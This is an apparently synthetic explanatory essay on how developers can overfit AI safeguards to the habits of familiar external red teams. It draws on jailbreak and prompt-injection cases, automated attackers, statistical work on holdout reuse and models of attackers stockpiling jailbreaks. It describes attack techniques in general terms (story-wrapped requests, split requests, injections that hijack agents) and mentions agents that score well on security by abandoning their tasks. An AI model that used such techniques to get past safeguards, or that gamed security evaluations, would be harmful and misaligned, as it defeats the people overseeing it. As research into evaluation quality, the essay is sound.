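# Evaluation gaming when AI developers learn the habits of external red teams

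## What external red teams measure and what developers learn from them

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. The computer security field adopted the practice, and AI developers followed. An external red team is a group of people outside the developer who attack its AI system, by agreement or on their own initiative.

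The developer fixes what the testers find, and the same testers often come back to attack the next version. If they succeed less often, the new version may resist attackers in general, or it may resist only the methods these testers prefer, which the developer has had time to study. The test result is the same in both cases, but someone new using other methods would quickly discover the difference. This problem is commonly called "evaluation gaming", though it can happen without anyone intending it.

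In an invented example, a newspaper runs a chatbot that gives hints for the daily crossword but must not reveal the solution until the next morning. The newspaper has trained the chatbot to refuse requests for the solution and has put a filter on its replies. Both are safeguards, measures meant to stop misuse. A reader who gets the solution anyway, say by wrapping the request in a story, has found a jailbreak, which is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A method that works on nearly every puzzle is a universal jailbreak, although studies differ on how many requests in a domain a method must work on to count as universal. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the chatbot reads while doing its job, such as a web page about crosswords. Prompt injection is more dangerous for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks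 for a user, because they read a great deal of other people's text and can run code or handle private data.

### From access to retest

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs a red-teaming campaign. The company picks testers to fit its open questions about a model, decides which version they may attack, gives them an interface and instructions, and afterwards turns their findings into evaluations. Testing a version without safeguards shows what an attacker could gain at worst, while testing one with safeguards shows how hard they are to get past. Only the released product includes every protection, and by then the public is using it. Testers usually record each finding in a set format, with the prompt, the output, the kind of harm and a severity rating, which makes it easier for OpenAI to add their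 attacks to its own safety tests.

Government testers get deeper access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test leading models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave them versions of its Claude models with and without safeguards, prototype filters, and documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. It also gave them the filters' scores for each attempt, which show testers how close the attempt came to succeeding.

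OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the work then proceeds in rounds. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, AISI probed the safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI probed them again. The two met about once a week, and the work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. CAISI meanwhile found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and combined them with a hijacking of the agent in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

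Later releases went through similar cycles of testing and revision. For a pair of voice models, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports a baseline test before any safety training and two more rounds as the safeguards improved, with internal and external testers taking part. Developers decide whether to grant early access, however. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld a new model from AISI in September 2026, so the institute could not test it while its findings could still change the safeguards before launch.

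The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for this testing, which are to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help developers strengthen their systems. These purposes conflict when one team serves both, because any attack that helps a developer repair a system becomes less useful for measuring that system afterwards.

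### Three measures of robustness

The most common measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, on which the attack succeeds. Another is the time experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which AISI has published for successive models. A third is the money or computing power needed to find one, which independent testers can use to compare models from different companies. The last two measure how hard an attack is to find, but a universal jailbreak that took weeks to find may take seconds to reuse. The success rate measures how well an attack works once somebody has it.

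Two results can be meaningfully compared only if they share the same number of attempts, set of requests, judge of what counts as a success, and attacker access. The reasoning comes from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on the criterion of success, the distribution of requests and the conditions under which the attacker works. If two rates estimate different probabilities, the difference between them doesn't show which system is safer.

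The number of attempts can affect a red team's success rate more than any other factor. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose the crossword chatbot leaks the solution once in a hundred tries. A tester with 392 tries, the number in one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, would get the solution at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, to a small open model, Llama 2 7B Chat. An earlier study had reported a 31% success rate for those requests with one try each. With 50 tries each, at a setting that makes replies more random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The earlier study's best jailbreak method had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

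The test requests themselves can also be a problem. Among ten supposedly forbidden political requests in the same collection, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two broke no rule. It also matters who picks the requests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided for the test.

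Judges, which are often AI models themselves, miss some successful attacks and flag some harmless replies. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of successful attacks that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate will then average TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α). Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, it reports a success rate of 60%. If it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second, it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, yet its errors produce the whole gap between them. This problem affects retests because a retrained model may phrase its replies differently. Two judges often mistook a safe reply peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

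OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and turned off account bans. Real attackers have neither advantage, so AISI's experts could find some failures far more easily than an outsider could. If a developer grants less access next time, finding failures will probably take longer even if the safeguards have not changed.

Even when all four match, a return visit differs from a first visit, because the developer has by then seen how the testers work.

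### How testers' habits reach the developer

The best-documented way developers learn from external red teams is by reading their reports. OpenAI took a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found against its monitors, improved the monitors against that set, and measured the improvement on the same set. The resulting score is a fair check on whether the repair worked, but weak evidence of how well the monitors would stop anyone else's jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, OpenAI ran regression tests, which check that old faults stay fixed, against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. It also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers, which could have found new jailbreaks.

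Developers can also use testers' inputs directly in training. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a common method in which developers reward a model for resisting malicious inputs collected from human red teamers, other language models or real attacks. They warn that these collections are small, so a model can quickly overfit, learning to resist the attack patterns in the collection while remaining vulnerable to attackers who adapt. In its account of the AISI work, OpenAI confirms that some reports led to focused training of its classifiers, which separate harmful text from harmless, but does not say whether that training included full transcripts. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI also used testers' prompts to build automated tests for the image generator DALL-E 3, with GPT-4 writing more prompts from the originals to enlarge the set.

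Repeated work with the same testers is also documented, and both companies recommend it. Anthropic kept daily channels open with the government teams during critical phases and credits long collaboration with uncovering more complex flaws. Over time, the testers learn the system, which tends to help them find more flaws, but the developer also learns the testers' habits, which tends to help them find fewer. By the end of the 2025 work, AISI judged that evading OpenAI's full set of safeguards took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. That is good evidence of resistance to one very well-informed attacker, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty was specific to AISI's style of attack.

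A developer could go further and build an automated attacker that imitates its testers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, includes material for this, a catalogue of 27 strategies that other researchers drew from entries to an attack competition. Like human testers, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, tries an attack, observes the response and revises the attack. But Wallace and colleagues trained it by self-play, in which attacker and defender models improve against each other, and it found more working attacks than human red teamers did in scenarios from a public competition. That design doesn't copy any particular team, so imitating named testers remains only a possibility.

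Developers might also learn a red team's habits from logs of its test traffic, though this is the most speculative route. AISI's attempts set off moderation flags, so OpenAI's systems evidently registered some of them. A developer could train on such records without waiting for a report, but OpenAI does not describe doing so.

### Three responses to one finding

Suppose an external team gets the crossword solution from the newspaper's chatbot by asking for it inside a story, and sends the newspaper the prompt. The newspaper can block that exact prompt, or train the chatbot to recognise the request inside any story. Training of this kind addresses an attack family, which is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness, whatever their wording. The newspaper can also try to reduce the success of attacks across families, for instance by comparing every reply with the solution before the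 reader sees it. The table gives invented results for each choice, in successful attacks per 100 attempts.

| Attack on the crossword chatbot | Before any fix | Exact prompt blocked | Story family fixed | Success reduced across families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reported story prompt | 60 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Other stories | 50 | 49 | 4 | 6 |
| A request split over several questions, which the newspaper has never seen | 50 | 50 | 48 | 8 |

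A team that returns with fresh stories will notice at once that blocking one prompt achieved almost nothing. Fixing the story family works far better against anyone who uses stories, but a stranger who splits the request still succeeds 48 times in 100. The newspaper has made a tester-specific gain, a rise in measured robustness that holds against familiar testers but not against attackers who use other methods. Comparing every reply with the solution produces a general gain, which also holds against attack families the developer has not seen. A returning team that knows only stories would measure 4 successes in 100 against the family fix and 6 against the reply check, so it would recommend the family fix, which is the worse safeguard.

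Developers' fixes vary in breadth. Anthropic patched several weaknesses that government testers found in its early filters. When the testers produced a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI widened its coverage with universal jailbreaks from an automated search that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. A search that large can find families of jailbreaks that no tester has reported, but its size alone does not prove that it did.

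Deciding where one family ends and another begins takes judgement. *PIPETTE* (2026), a method for training agents against prompt injection, uses a language model to remove task-specific details from each successful injection and break it into reusable components, or "strategy primitives". It does this because a familiar strategy can appear in new wording and one injection can combine several strategies. A developer with a thousand reported prompts may have seen only a handful of these primitives.

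This can happen without bad faith. The newspaper repaired the fault that its testers reported and then checked the repair, as any careful engineer would. Nobody had shown it the split request, so it had no known fault there to repair. Testers have limited time and favourite methods, developers fix what the testers report, and the retest repeats much of the original test. A developer trying to deceive could end up with the same numbers, so readers cannot infer motive from them.

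### The charge of vagueness

Some researchers doubt that red teaming can support claims about safety at all. Feffer and colleagues examined 104 research papers and six exercises, mostly by companies, and found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it or what to disclose afterwards. Testers with little time kept returning to risks where harmful output was easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. None of the six exercises led a developer to hold back its model, and outsiders often could not tell whether the fixes had worked. They argue that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a show of protection that reassures regulators without solving the problem.

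*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that the systems themselves make evaluation difficult. Earlier research on image classifiers could define an attack exactly, for example as a change of at most 8/255 to each pixel, and could count wrong labels. With a language model, any text might be an attack, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Developers also patch their models without announcing it, which makes meaningful comparison nearly impossible. A returning red team may not know which of its old attacks the developer has already addressed.

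Even critics of red teaming see value in it. Feffer and colleagues report that in all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. Rando and colleagues think it is worthwhile to demonstrate an attack on a real system when the potential harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can define the harm precisely. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt from their criticism red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" and does not try to measure anything. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent was useful in this way because it revealed two vulnerabilities that OpenAI could fix without agreeing on a definition of red teaming or a success rate. One working attack proves that a weakness exists. The claim that a new version is safer rests on failed attacks, which are much weaker evidence, especially when they come from the testers the developer knew best.

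## Why a repeated test can overstate progress: the theory

A small model shows how far a returning red team's result can differ from the risk that other attackers pose. Suppose the newspaper's crossword chatbot is vulnerable to twenty attack families, and an attempt from any family gets the solution half the time. The red team makes 80% of its attempts in four favourite families and spreads the rest evenly over the other sixteen. Real attackers spread their attempts evenly over all twenty.

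### One red team and twenty attack families

On the first visit, every family works equally well, so the red team's habits don't matter. The red team and the real attackers both have an attack success rate of 50%, counted per attempt. The newspaper then reads the red team's report and completely blocks the team's four favourite families. When the red team returns, 80% of its attempts fall in the blocked families and fail. Half of the remaining 20% succeed, so its rate is 10%. Only a fifth of real attackers' attempts fall in the blocked families, so their rate drops to 40%. An attacker who works out which families still function and uses only those still succeeds 50% of the time.

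Now suppose the newspaper had instead found a fix that cut success in every family to 10%. The red team would again measure 10%, but this time that would be the success rate for everyone. The table gives in brackets the average number of attempts needed for a first success, which is 1/p if each attempt succeeds with probability p.

| Attacker | Before any fix | Four families blocked | Every family cut to 10% |
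|---|---|---|---|
| Red team with four favourites | 50% (2 attempts) | 10% (10) | 10% (10) |
| Real attacker, spread evenly | 50% (2) | 40% (2.5) | 10% (10) |
| Attacker who switches to the open families | 50% (2) | 50% (2) | 10% (10) |

Either fix makes the chatbot five times as hard to break by the red team's count. But after the narrow fix, a real attacker needs on average only half an attempt more than before. With ten attempts, that attacker gets the solution at least once 99.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the fix.

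The red team could tell the two fixes apart from its own log, but not from its overall success rate. In either case, about ten of its 100 attempts succeed. After the narrow fix, all ten successes come from the sixteen families it rarely uses, where half of its 20 attempts work. After the broad fix, only about two come from those families and eight come from its favourites. A breakdown by attack family would therefore be far more useful to an outsider than the published total. The breakdown only helps if the red team has tried the less-used families at least a little. A team that used only its favourites would rate the narrow fix higher, like the team that knew only stories.

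For convenience, the model assumes that all families start out equally effective, attackers pick a family afresh for each attempt, a fix in one family has no effect on the others, and the red team keeps its habits. It also assumes that real attackers spread their attempts evenly across families and that the reader of the model knows this.

The overstatement comes entirely from the mismatch between the red team's choices and the attackers' choices. If the red team makes a share s of its attempts in the four blocked families, its success rate after the fix is 50% × (1 − s), while the real attackers' rate stays at 40%. At s = 20%, the red team spreads its attempts as evenly as the attackers do and also measures 40%. At s = 50% it measures 25%, and at s = 95% it measures 2.5%.

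This is also the best argument for using familiar testers. Experienced red-teamers may favour certain attack families because real attackers do. If both groups favoured the same ones, the red team's 10% would be correct for both, but only until the attackers noticed that their usual methods had stopped working.

Some spillover between families would not remove the problem either. If blocking the red team's four favourite families also halved success in the other sixteen, the red team would measure a 5% success rate, while real attackers would succeed 20% of the time. Everyone would be safer, but the measured rate would still be only a quarter of the real one.

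### Reusing a test set

Statisticians have studied a similar problem. Researchers who train a model usually set aside some data, called a holdout set, only for testing. As long as nothing about the model depends on the holdout, the model's score on it is a fair estimate of how the model will do on new data. But researchers rarely use a holdout only once. They change the model, test it again and keep the changes that raised the score, including those that raised it by luck.

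In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how much luck alone can raise a test score. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels assigned at random, and split them into a training half and a holdout half. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training half, kept those with a similar correlation in the holdout, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both halves, although its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random. This happened even though the analyst had used the holdout only to check one attribute at a time, which most people would consider good practice.

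Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a classifier is, and the algorithm compares the answers from the training data and the holdout. If they roughly agree, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the holdout answer was similar. If they disagree, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added. After a set number of disagreements, it stops answering.

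The guarantee takes the form of a required sample size. Suppose the analyst asks m questions, at most B of which expose a misleading training result, and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth with probability at least 1 − β. Up to a constant factor, the holdout then needs

n ≈ (ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

data points. The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so a holdout can answer a huge number of them if few catch the analyst overfitting. A simpler argument in the same paper explains why. If the feedback so far amounts to k bits, it can have sent the analyst down at most 2^k different paths, and the chance that a lucky result misleads her grows by at most that factor. Ten yes-or-no answers multiply the risk by no more than 1,024, which a large enough holdout can absorb. The proof needs generous constants, and Dwork and colleagues used looser settings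 in their own experiment, where the method still prevented the overfitting.

Machine learning competitions face this problem because participants can submit predictions repeatedly and see on a public leaderboard how well each submission did on hidden labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to cheat. A participant submits k sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. Each set kept agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these advantages. On an ordinary leaderboard with n hidden labels, this can inflate the participant's score by an amount that grows like √(k/n), even though the participant has learned nothing about the task.

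The Ladder, their alternative, shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Its worst-case error grows like (log k / n)^(1/3), and they prove that no leaderboard can do better than √(log k / n). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by 10 but the Ladder's by only about 1.4. These formulas leave out constants, so they don't give the error for any particular competition. The protection also weakens if one participant uses several accounts. A follow-up, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), calculates that the test set must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts, to roughly M/ε³ data points for M accounts and an error of ε. For simplicity, it covers only yes-or-no predictions.

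Reusing a test does not always do harm. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, and found little overfitting. The top submissions did slightly worse on the data behind the public leaderboard than on the data Kaggle kept back for the final ranking. They explain that people who use a score only to check whether a new version clearly beats the last one behave much like the Ladder. A developer who used a red team this way could probably go back to it many times, but developers get much more from red teams than a score.

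### Why red teaming is harder to protect

Both sets of guarantees assume that the test items are independent random draws from the population that matters. A red team's attacks don't meet this assumption, because the testers choose them. This problem is worse than overfitting because more data cannot solve it. In the twenty-family model, the gap between the red team's 10% and the real attackers' 40% would remain after a million attempts. A thousand attempts in four families provide a lot of information about those families but almost none about the other sixteen, so the effective sample for judging general robustness is closer to four than to a thousand.

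The developer also receives the attacks themselves. Thresholdout works because the analyst never sees the holdout directly and learns only a few bits about it. A single vulnerability report contains thousands of bits, and a developer can train on it. A red team could imitate the Ladder by telling the developer only whether the new version was clearly better than the last. Its attacks would remain useful for testing, but the developer would not know what to fix. A compromise is to report some attacks and keep others as held-out attacks, hidden from the developer and saved for a later test.

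Red-teamers have an advantage over a holdout set because they learn. Suppose the red team in the model abandons a family after five failures in a row, and starts its second visit with the four families it used to favour. Its first twenty attempts fail, and it then moves on to families that still work. It succeeds in about 40 of 100 attempts, which matches the real attackers' rate, so its success rate no longer overstates progress.

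The same behaviour makes another common measure, the effort needed to find a working attack, less reliable. This team's first success comes after 22 attempts on average, compared with 2 on the first visit, so the chatbot would appear eleven times as hard to break, although an attacker without those habits would hardly notice a difference. Times to a first jailbreak therefore need particular care when the testers have worked on an earlier version, because they may have spent some of that time discovering that their old methods no longer work.

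### When an announced test works better

The developer described so far only reacts to what testers find. A developer who can predict the next test may also choose what to fix with that test in mind. Teachers face the same temptation when they know what an exam will cover. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Lazear (2006) asked whether it would be better not to tell them.

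Lazear used speeding drivers as an example. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep their positions secret, drivers must weigh the chance of a fine on every stretch of road, and they either slow down everywhere or decide the risk is worth taking and speed everywhere. Lazear concluded that the best rule depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. A vague standard produces better results for able students, who learn easily. For students who find learning hard, it is better to announce exactly what the test requires, because incentives spread over all the material would be too weak to motivate them.

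The same reasoning applies to the twenty attack families. Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers can examine only four families, each failed test costs the developer 10 units in delay or bad publicity, and fixing a family costs 1 unit. If the testers announce their four families, the developer fixes only those four. If they choose four at random and keep the choice secret, each family has a one-in-five chance of being tested, so leaving it open costs 2 units on average. That is more than the cost of a fix, so the developer fixes all twenty.

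Now suppose a fix costs 3 units. Under the secret test, the developer expects to lose only 2 units per open family, so it fixes nothing. Under the announced test, it still fixes four families, because failing on any of them would cost 10 units. If a fix blocks a family completely, an attacker who spreads attempts evenly across families succeeds 40% of the time after the announced test, whatever a fix costs. After the secret test, the attacker's success rate is 0% when fixes are cheap and 50% when they are expensive. More testing capacity can change the developer's choice. If testers could examine seven families in secret, the expected loss would rise to 3.5 units per open family, and even the expensive fixes would be worthwhile.

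A familiar red team runs something close to an announced test, even if it never tells the developer what it plans to try, because the developer can predict its attacks from its earlier reports. Lazear's reasoning implies that this is a poor arrangement for a wealthy developer with a strong security staff, which could have prepared for many more attacks. It may suit a small developer well, since the developer will at least defend against the attacks it expects. Schools, car makers and banks have all had to make a similar choice about how predictable their tests should be.

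Two features of AI testing weaken the comparison. A driver knows where the road is, but nobody has a complete list of attack families. A secret test can encourage a developer to look for unknown weaknesses, but the search may cost a lot and find nothing, so fewer developers will think it worthwhile than the calculation suggests. The penalty is also uncertain, because the testing agreements with AISI and CAISI are voluntary and a developer could decline a test harsh enough to change its behaviour.

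### Attackers who may be waiting

The twenty-family model assumes that real attackers spread their attempts evenly. In practice nobody knows how they behave, because evaluators see only the attacks that have been used and noticed. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that these may be the weaker ones. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and fix. An attacker with a very good jailbreak might therefore save it for a later, more capable model, which would be a more valuable target. Current safeguards would then look stronger than they are.

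The essay turns this into a formula. Let h be the half-life of an unused jailbreak, the time in which it has an even chance of ceasing to work. Let τ be the time in which AI capabilities double, and assume that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

and the best delay is h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative. For τ the essay uses 4.3 months, the rate at which METR, a research group, has found the length of tasks that AI systems can complete to be doubling. Waiting then pays only if the half-life exceeds about three months. With a half-life of a year, the attacker should wait 13 months. The jailbreak has a 47% chance of surviving that long and would be worth about four times as much, so its expected value nearly doubles.

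The result depends almost entirely on a jailbreak's half-life, which nobody has measured. The nearest evidence concerns zero-days, software flaws unknown to the maker. The Intercept (2017) reports a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart in which working exploits for such flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or more. According to CyberScoop, other people found only about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year. The essay cites a median survival of about five years from the same research. A half-life that long would imply waiting almost seven years to use a jailbreak.

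That seems far too long for a saved jailbreak. A software flaw can remain in the same code for years, but AI developers replace their models every few months and retrain the filters around them, so a saved jailbreak has to work on a system that did not exist when the attacker found the jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at AISI, reported that a model's capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and that greater resistance came from engineering investment instead. A saved jailbreak therefore need not fail just because the next model is more capable, but it could easily fail if the developer spends the intervening months on safeguards.

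The essay also assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak once. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a fuller model for cyberweapons, in which an attacker can use a weapon repeatedly until the target discovers it. They distinguish its persistence P, the chance that it survives another year unused, from its stealth S, the chance that it survives a year in which the attacker uses it. The attacker waits until the stakes reach some threshold T. If w is the value today of a dollar next year, q the probability that the stakes reach T in a given year, and G the average gain when they do, the weapon is worth

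V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S)).

In one of their examples, a die roll sets the stakes each year, P is 80%, S is 40% and w is 0.9. The weapon is worth 5.47 if the attacker uses it every year. Waiting for a 3 or higher raises its value to 5.77, but waiting for a 5 or 6 lowers it to 4.58. If the possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same formula shows that the attacker should wait for at least 8. If using the weapon does not make discovery any more likely, so that S also equals 80%, the attacker should use it every year regardless of the stakes.

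Waiting therefore makes sense for attackers who expect rare but very important occasions to attack, and whose weapon would keep working if held back but would soon be discovered and blocked if used. A government preparing for a crisis fits this well. A thief who sells stolen card details faces much the same stakes every day, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that such a criminal should attack as soon and for as long as possible. The essay's reasoning would favor waiting if AI progress made the thief's jailbreak more profitable each year, but even then a thief who can use it undetected has no reason to give up the earlier profits.

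The essay names two further conditions that may not hold: attackers must plan ahead, and developers must fix the jailbreaks they discover. It describes stockpiling by some well-funded groups as reasonably likely but documents no case. It also acknowledges that some new models remain vulnerable to very common jailbreaks, and an attacker gains nothing by hiding a jailbreak they expect the developer to leave unfixed.

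Some dangerous attackers are clearly not waiting to misuse AI. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* cites a hacker who used AI to develop a zero-day exploit before Google disrupted the operation. It also cites a Cambridge team's research on the jihadist group Boko Haram, whose cells have trained one another to jailbreak language models for help with explosives. These cases don't show how many other attackers are waiting, because an attacker who is saving a jailbreak leaves no incident to report.

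The same essay makes a more modest argument that doesn't depend on a stockpile. Many people with strong hacking skills may not attack AI models yet because the models can't do enough for them. As models improve, more of these people will have a reason to try, and they may use attack families that neither the red team nor today's attackers use. If one of them attacked the crossword chatbot with a twenty-first family that worked half the time, the fix that cut the other twenty families' success rate to 10% might have no effect on it.

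## Experiments that train against some attacks and test with others

In the twenty-family model, the newspaper fixed the red team's favourite families and did little to stop anyone else. Researchers can check whether real models behave this way by training a model to resist one set of attacks and then testing it with another set left out of training. If only attacks from the first set fail more often after training, the gain is tester-specific.

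Most of these experiments concern prompt injection, and many use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant with access to office files, Slack messages, bank accounts and travel bookings. Each test pairs a user's legitimate task with an attacker's goal, such as sending the attacker money. The attack success rate is the share of these pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A static attack gets one try at each pair, while an adaptive attack may get hundreds.

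### A stronger attacker, a weaker defender

*PIPETTE* compares two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both are language models trained by reinforcement learning. They write an injection, earn a reward if it works, and become more likely to write similar ones. The researchers ran each attacker against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 560 task pairs from a separate benchmark. They saved every injection that worked and trained fresh copies of the models to ignore them.

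Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the task pairs, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer, and it supplied 7,132 working injections to RL-Hammer's 4,282. Against Llama, the success rates were close, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer. The researchers then tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo pairs with three attacks not used in training, one static and two adaptive. The table gives the highest of the three attack success rates for each model. "Imitation" means the model learned to copy its own behaviour on clean text, and "reinforcement" means it was rewarded for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection.

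| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |

In three of the four comparisons, the more successful attacker produced the less robust model, but three of the four differences are only one or two tasks. Even the largest difference, 11 against 19, falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level if the two results are treated as independent samples. It is safer to conclude that two-thirds more training attacks produced no visible improvement on Qwen3-4B.

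The low rates for imitation are also less impressive because Llama became worse at ordinary tasks. With no attacker present, it completed 40.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before training and 15.5% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that stops using its tools or gives up early leaves an attacker fewer openings, so it can score well on security while failing at its job.

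The researchers suspected that PISmith's extra successes came from applying a few strategies to more tasks. Its reward encourages this because it is the same for a new strategy as for one that has already worked many times. Both attackers had some incentive to vary the text of their output, but they could do so without changing strategy, for example by changing letter case or adding irrelevant sentences.

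To test the suspicion, the researchers used strategy primitives, the reusable components described earlier. They turn a language model's descriptions of the working injections into vectors, the columns of a matrix X, and look for a dictionary D of components and weights Γ that minimise

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

The first term penalises descriptions that the dictionary reconstructs badly, and the second penalises using many components for one description. The result is a compact list of strategies. Another language model then scores from 0 to 1 how well the list explains attacks from a family that neither attacker produced.

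An attacker that keeps finding new strategies should score higher as its collection grows. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two of nine rounds. A third attacker, which earned extra reward for strategies missing from the list, reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. These results support the suspicion that RL-Hammer and PISmith stop finding new strategies, but the score measures this only indirectly. A growing collection cannot lose strategies, so PISmith's score should never have fallen. The researchers suggest that repeated strategies may have crowded rarer ones out of the dictionary.

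### The unseen family that got worse

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites what looks like a clear case of narrow training doing harm. The case comes from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the *PIPETTE* team. They used RL-Hammer to generate injections against Qwen3-4B automatically, added the successful ones to a collection of static attacks, and trained the model on the whole set. The generated injections clustered on two templates, and when they were added to the training, the success rate of an unseen attack family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

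The experiment is weaker evidence than the citation suggests. The 25.7% seems to be the success rate against the model before any training, since *PIPETTE* gives 25.71% for the same family against the same model with no defence. Showing that the added attacks did the harm would require a comparison with a model trained on the static attacks alone. The rise is also small, from about 108 to 129 of 420 task pairs.

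Other results from the same training improved. The average success rate of five static attacks outside the original collection, including the family whose results got worse, fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. An adaptive attack succeeded on 57.5% of 40 task pairs before the training and 40.0% after it.

The fall in the average is weak evidence of a general gain, though, because two of the five attacks use the same templates that RL-Hammer's injections had clustered on. Those two succeeded on 27.4% and 41.9% of pairs against the untrained model. If training had stopped them completely and changed nothing else, the average would have fallen by 13.9 points. It fell by 13.7, so nearly all of the fall could have come from the two attacks that resembled the training attacks. The adaptive result is more encouraging because that attacker could use any method, but the improvement was only seven tasks.

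He and colleagues got much better results when they trained another copy of the model to reason, before each action, about whether that action served the user's task. Average success across the five static attacks fell to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack's success fell to 27.5%. Like the newspaper's check on every reply, this safeguard examines what the system is about to do, which an attacker cannot disguise simply by rewording the injection. How far a gain extends therefore depends on what the model learns to do as well as on which attacks are used in training.

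### An attacker with only one opponent

Wallace and colleagues saw the same narrowing at OpenAI on a far larger scale. In early trials of self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. When they trained the attacker alone, it became good at breaking the defender it trained against but worse at breaking other models. They give no figures for either observation.

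Their remedy was to give the attacker many opponents, including models that resisted different kinds of attack, so that no single trick would beat them all. In one experiment, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models and then replayed the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the other models, which Wallace and colleagues take as a sign that the attacker had learned to probe each model for its own weaknesses.

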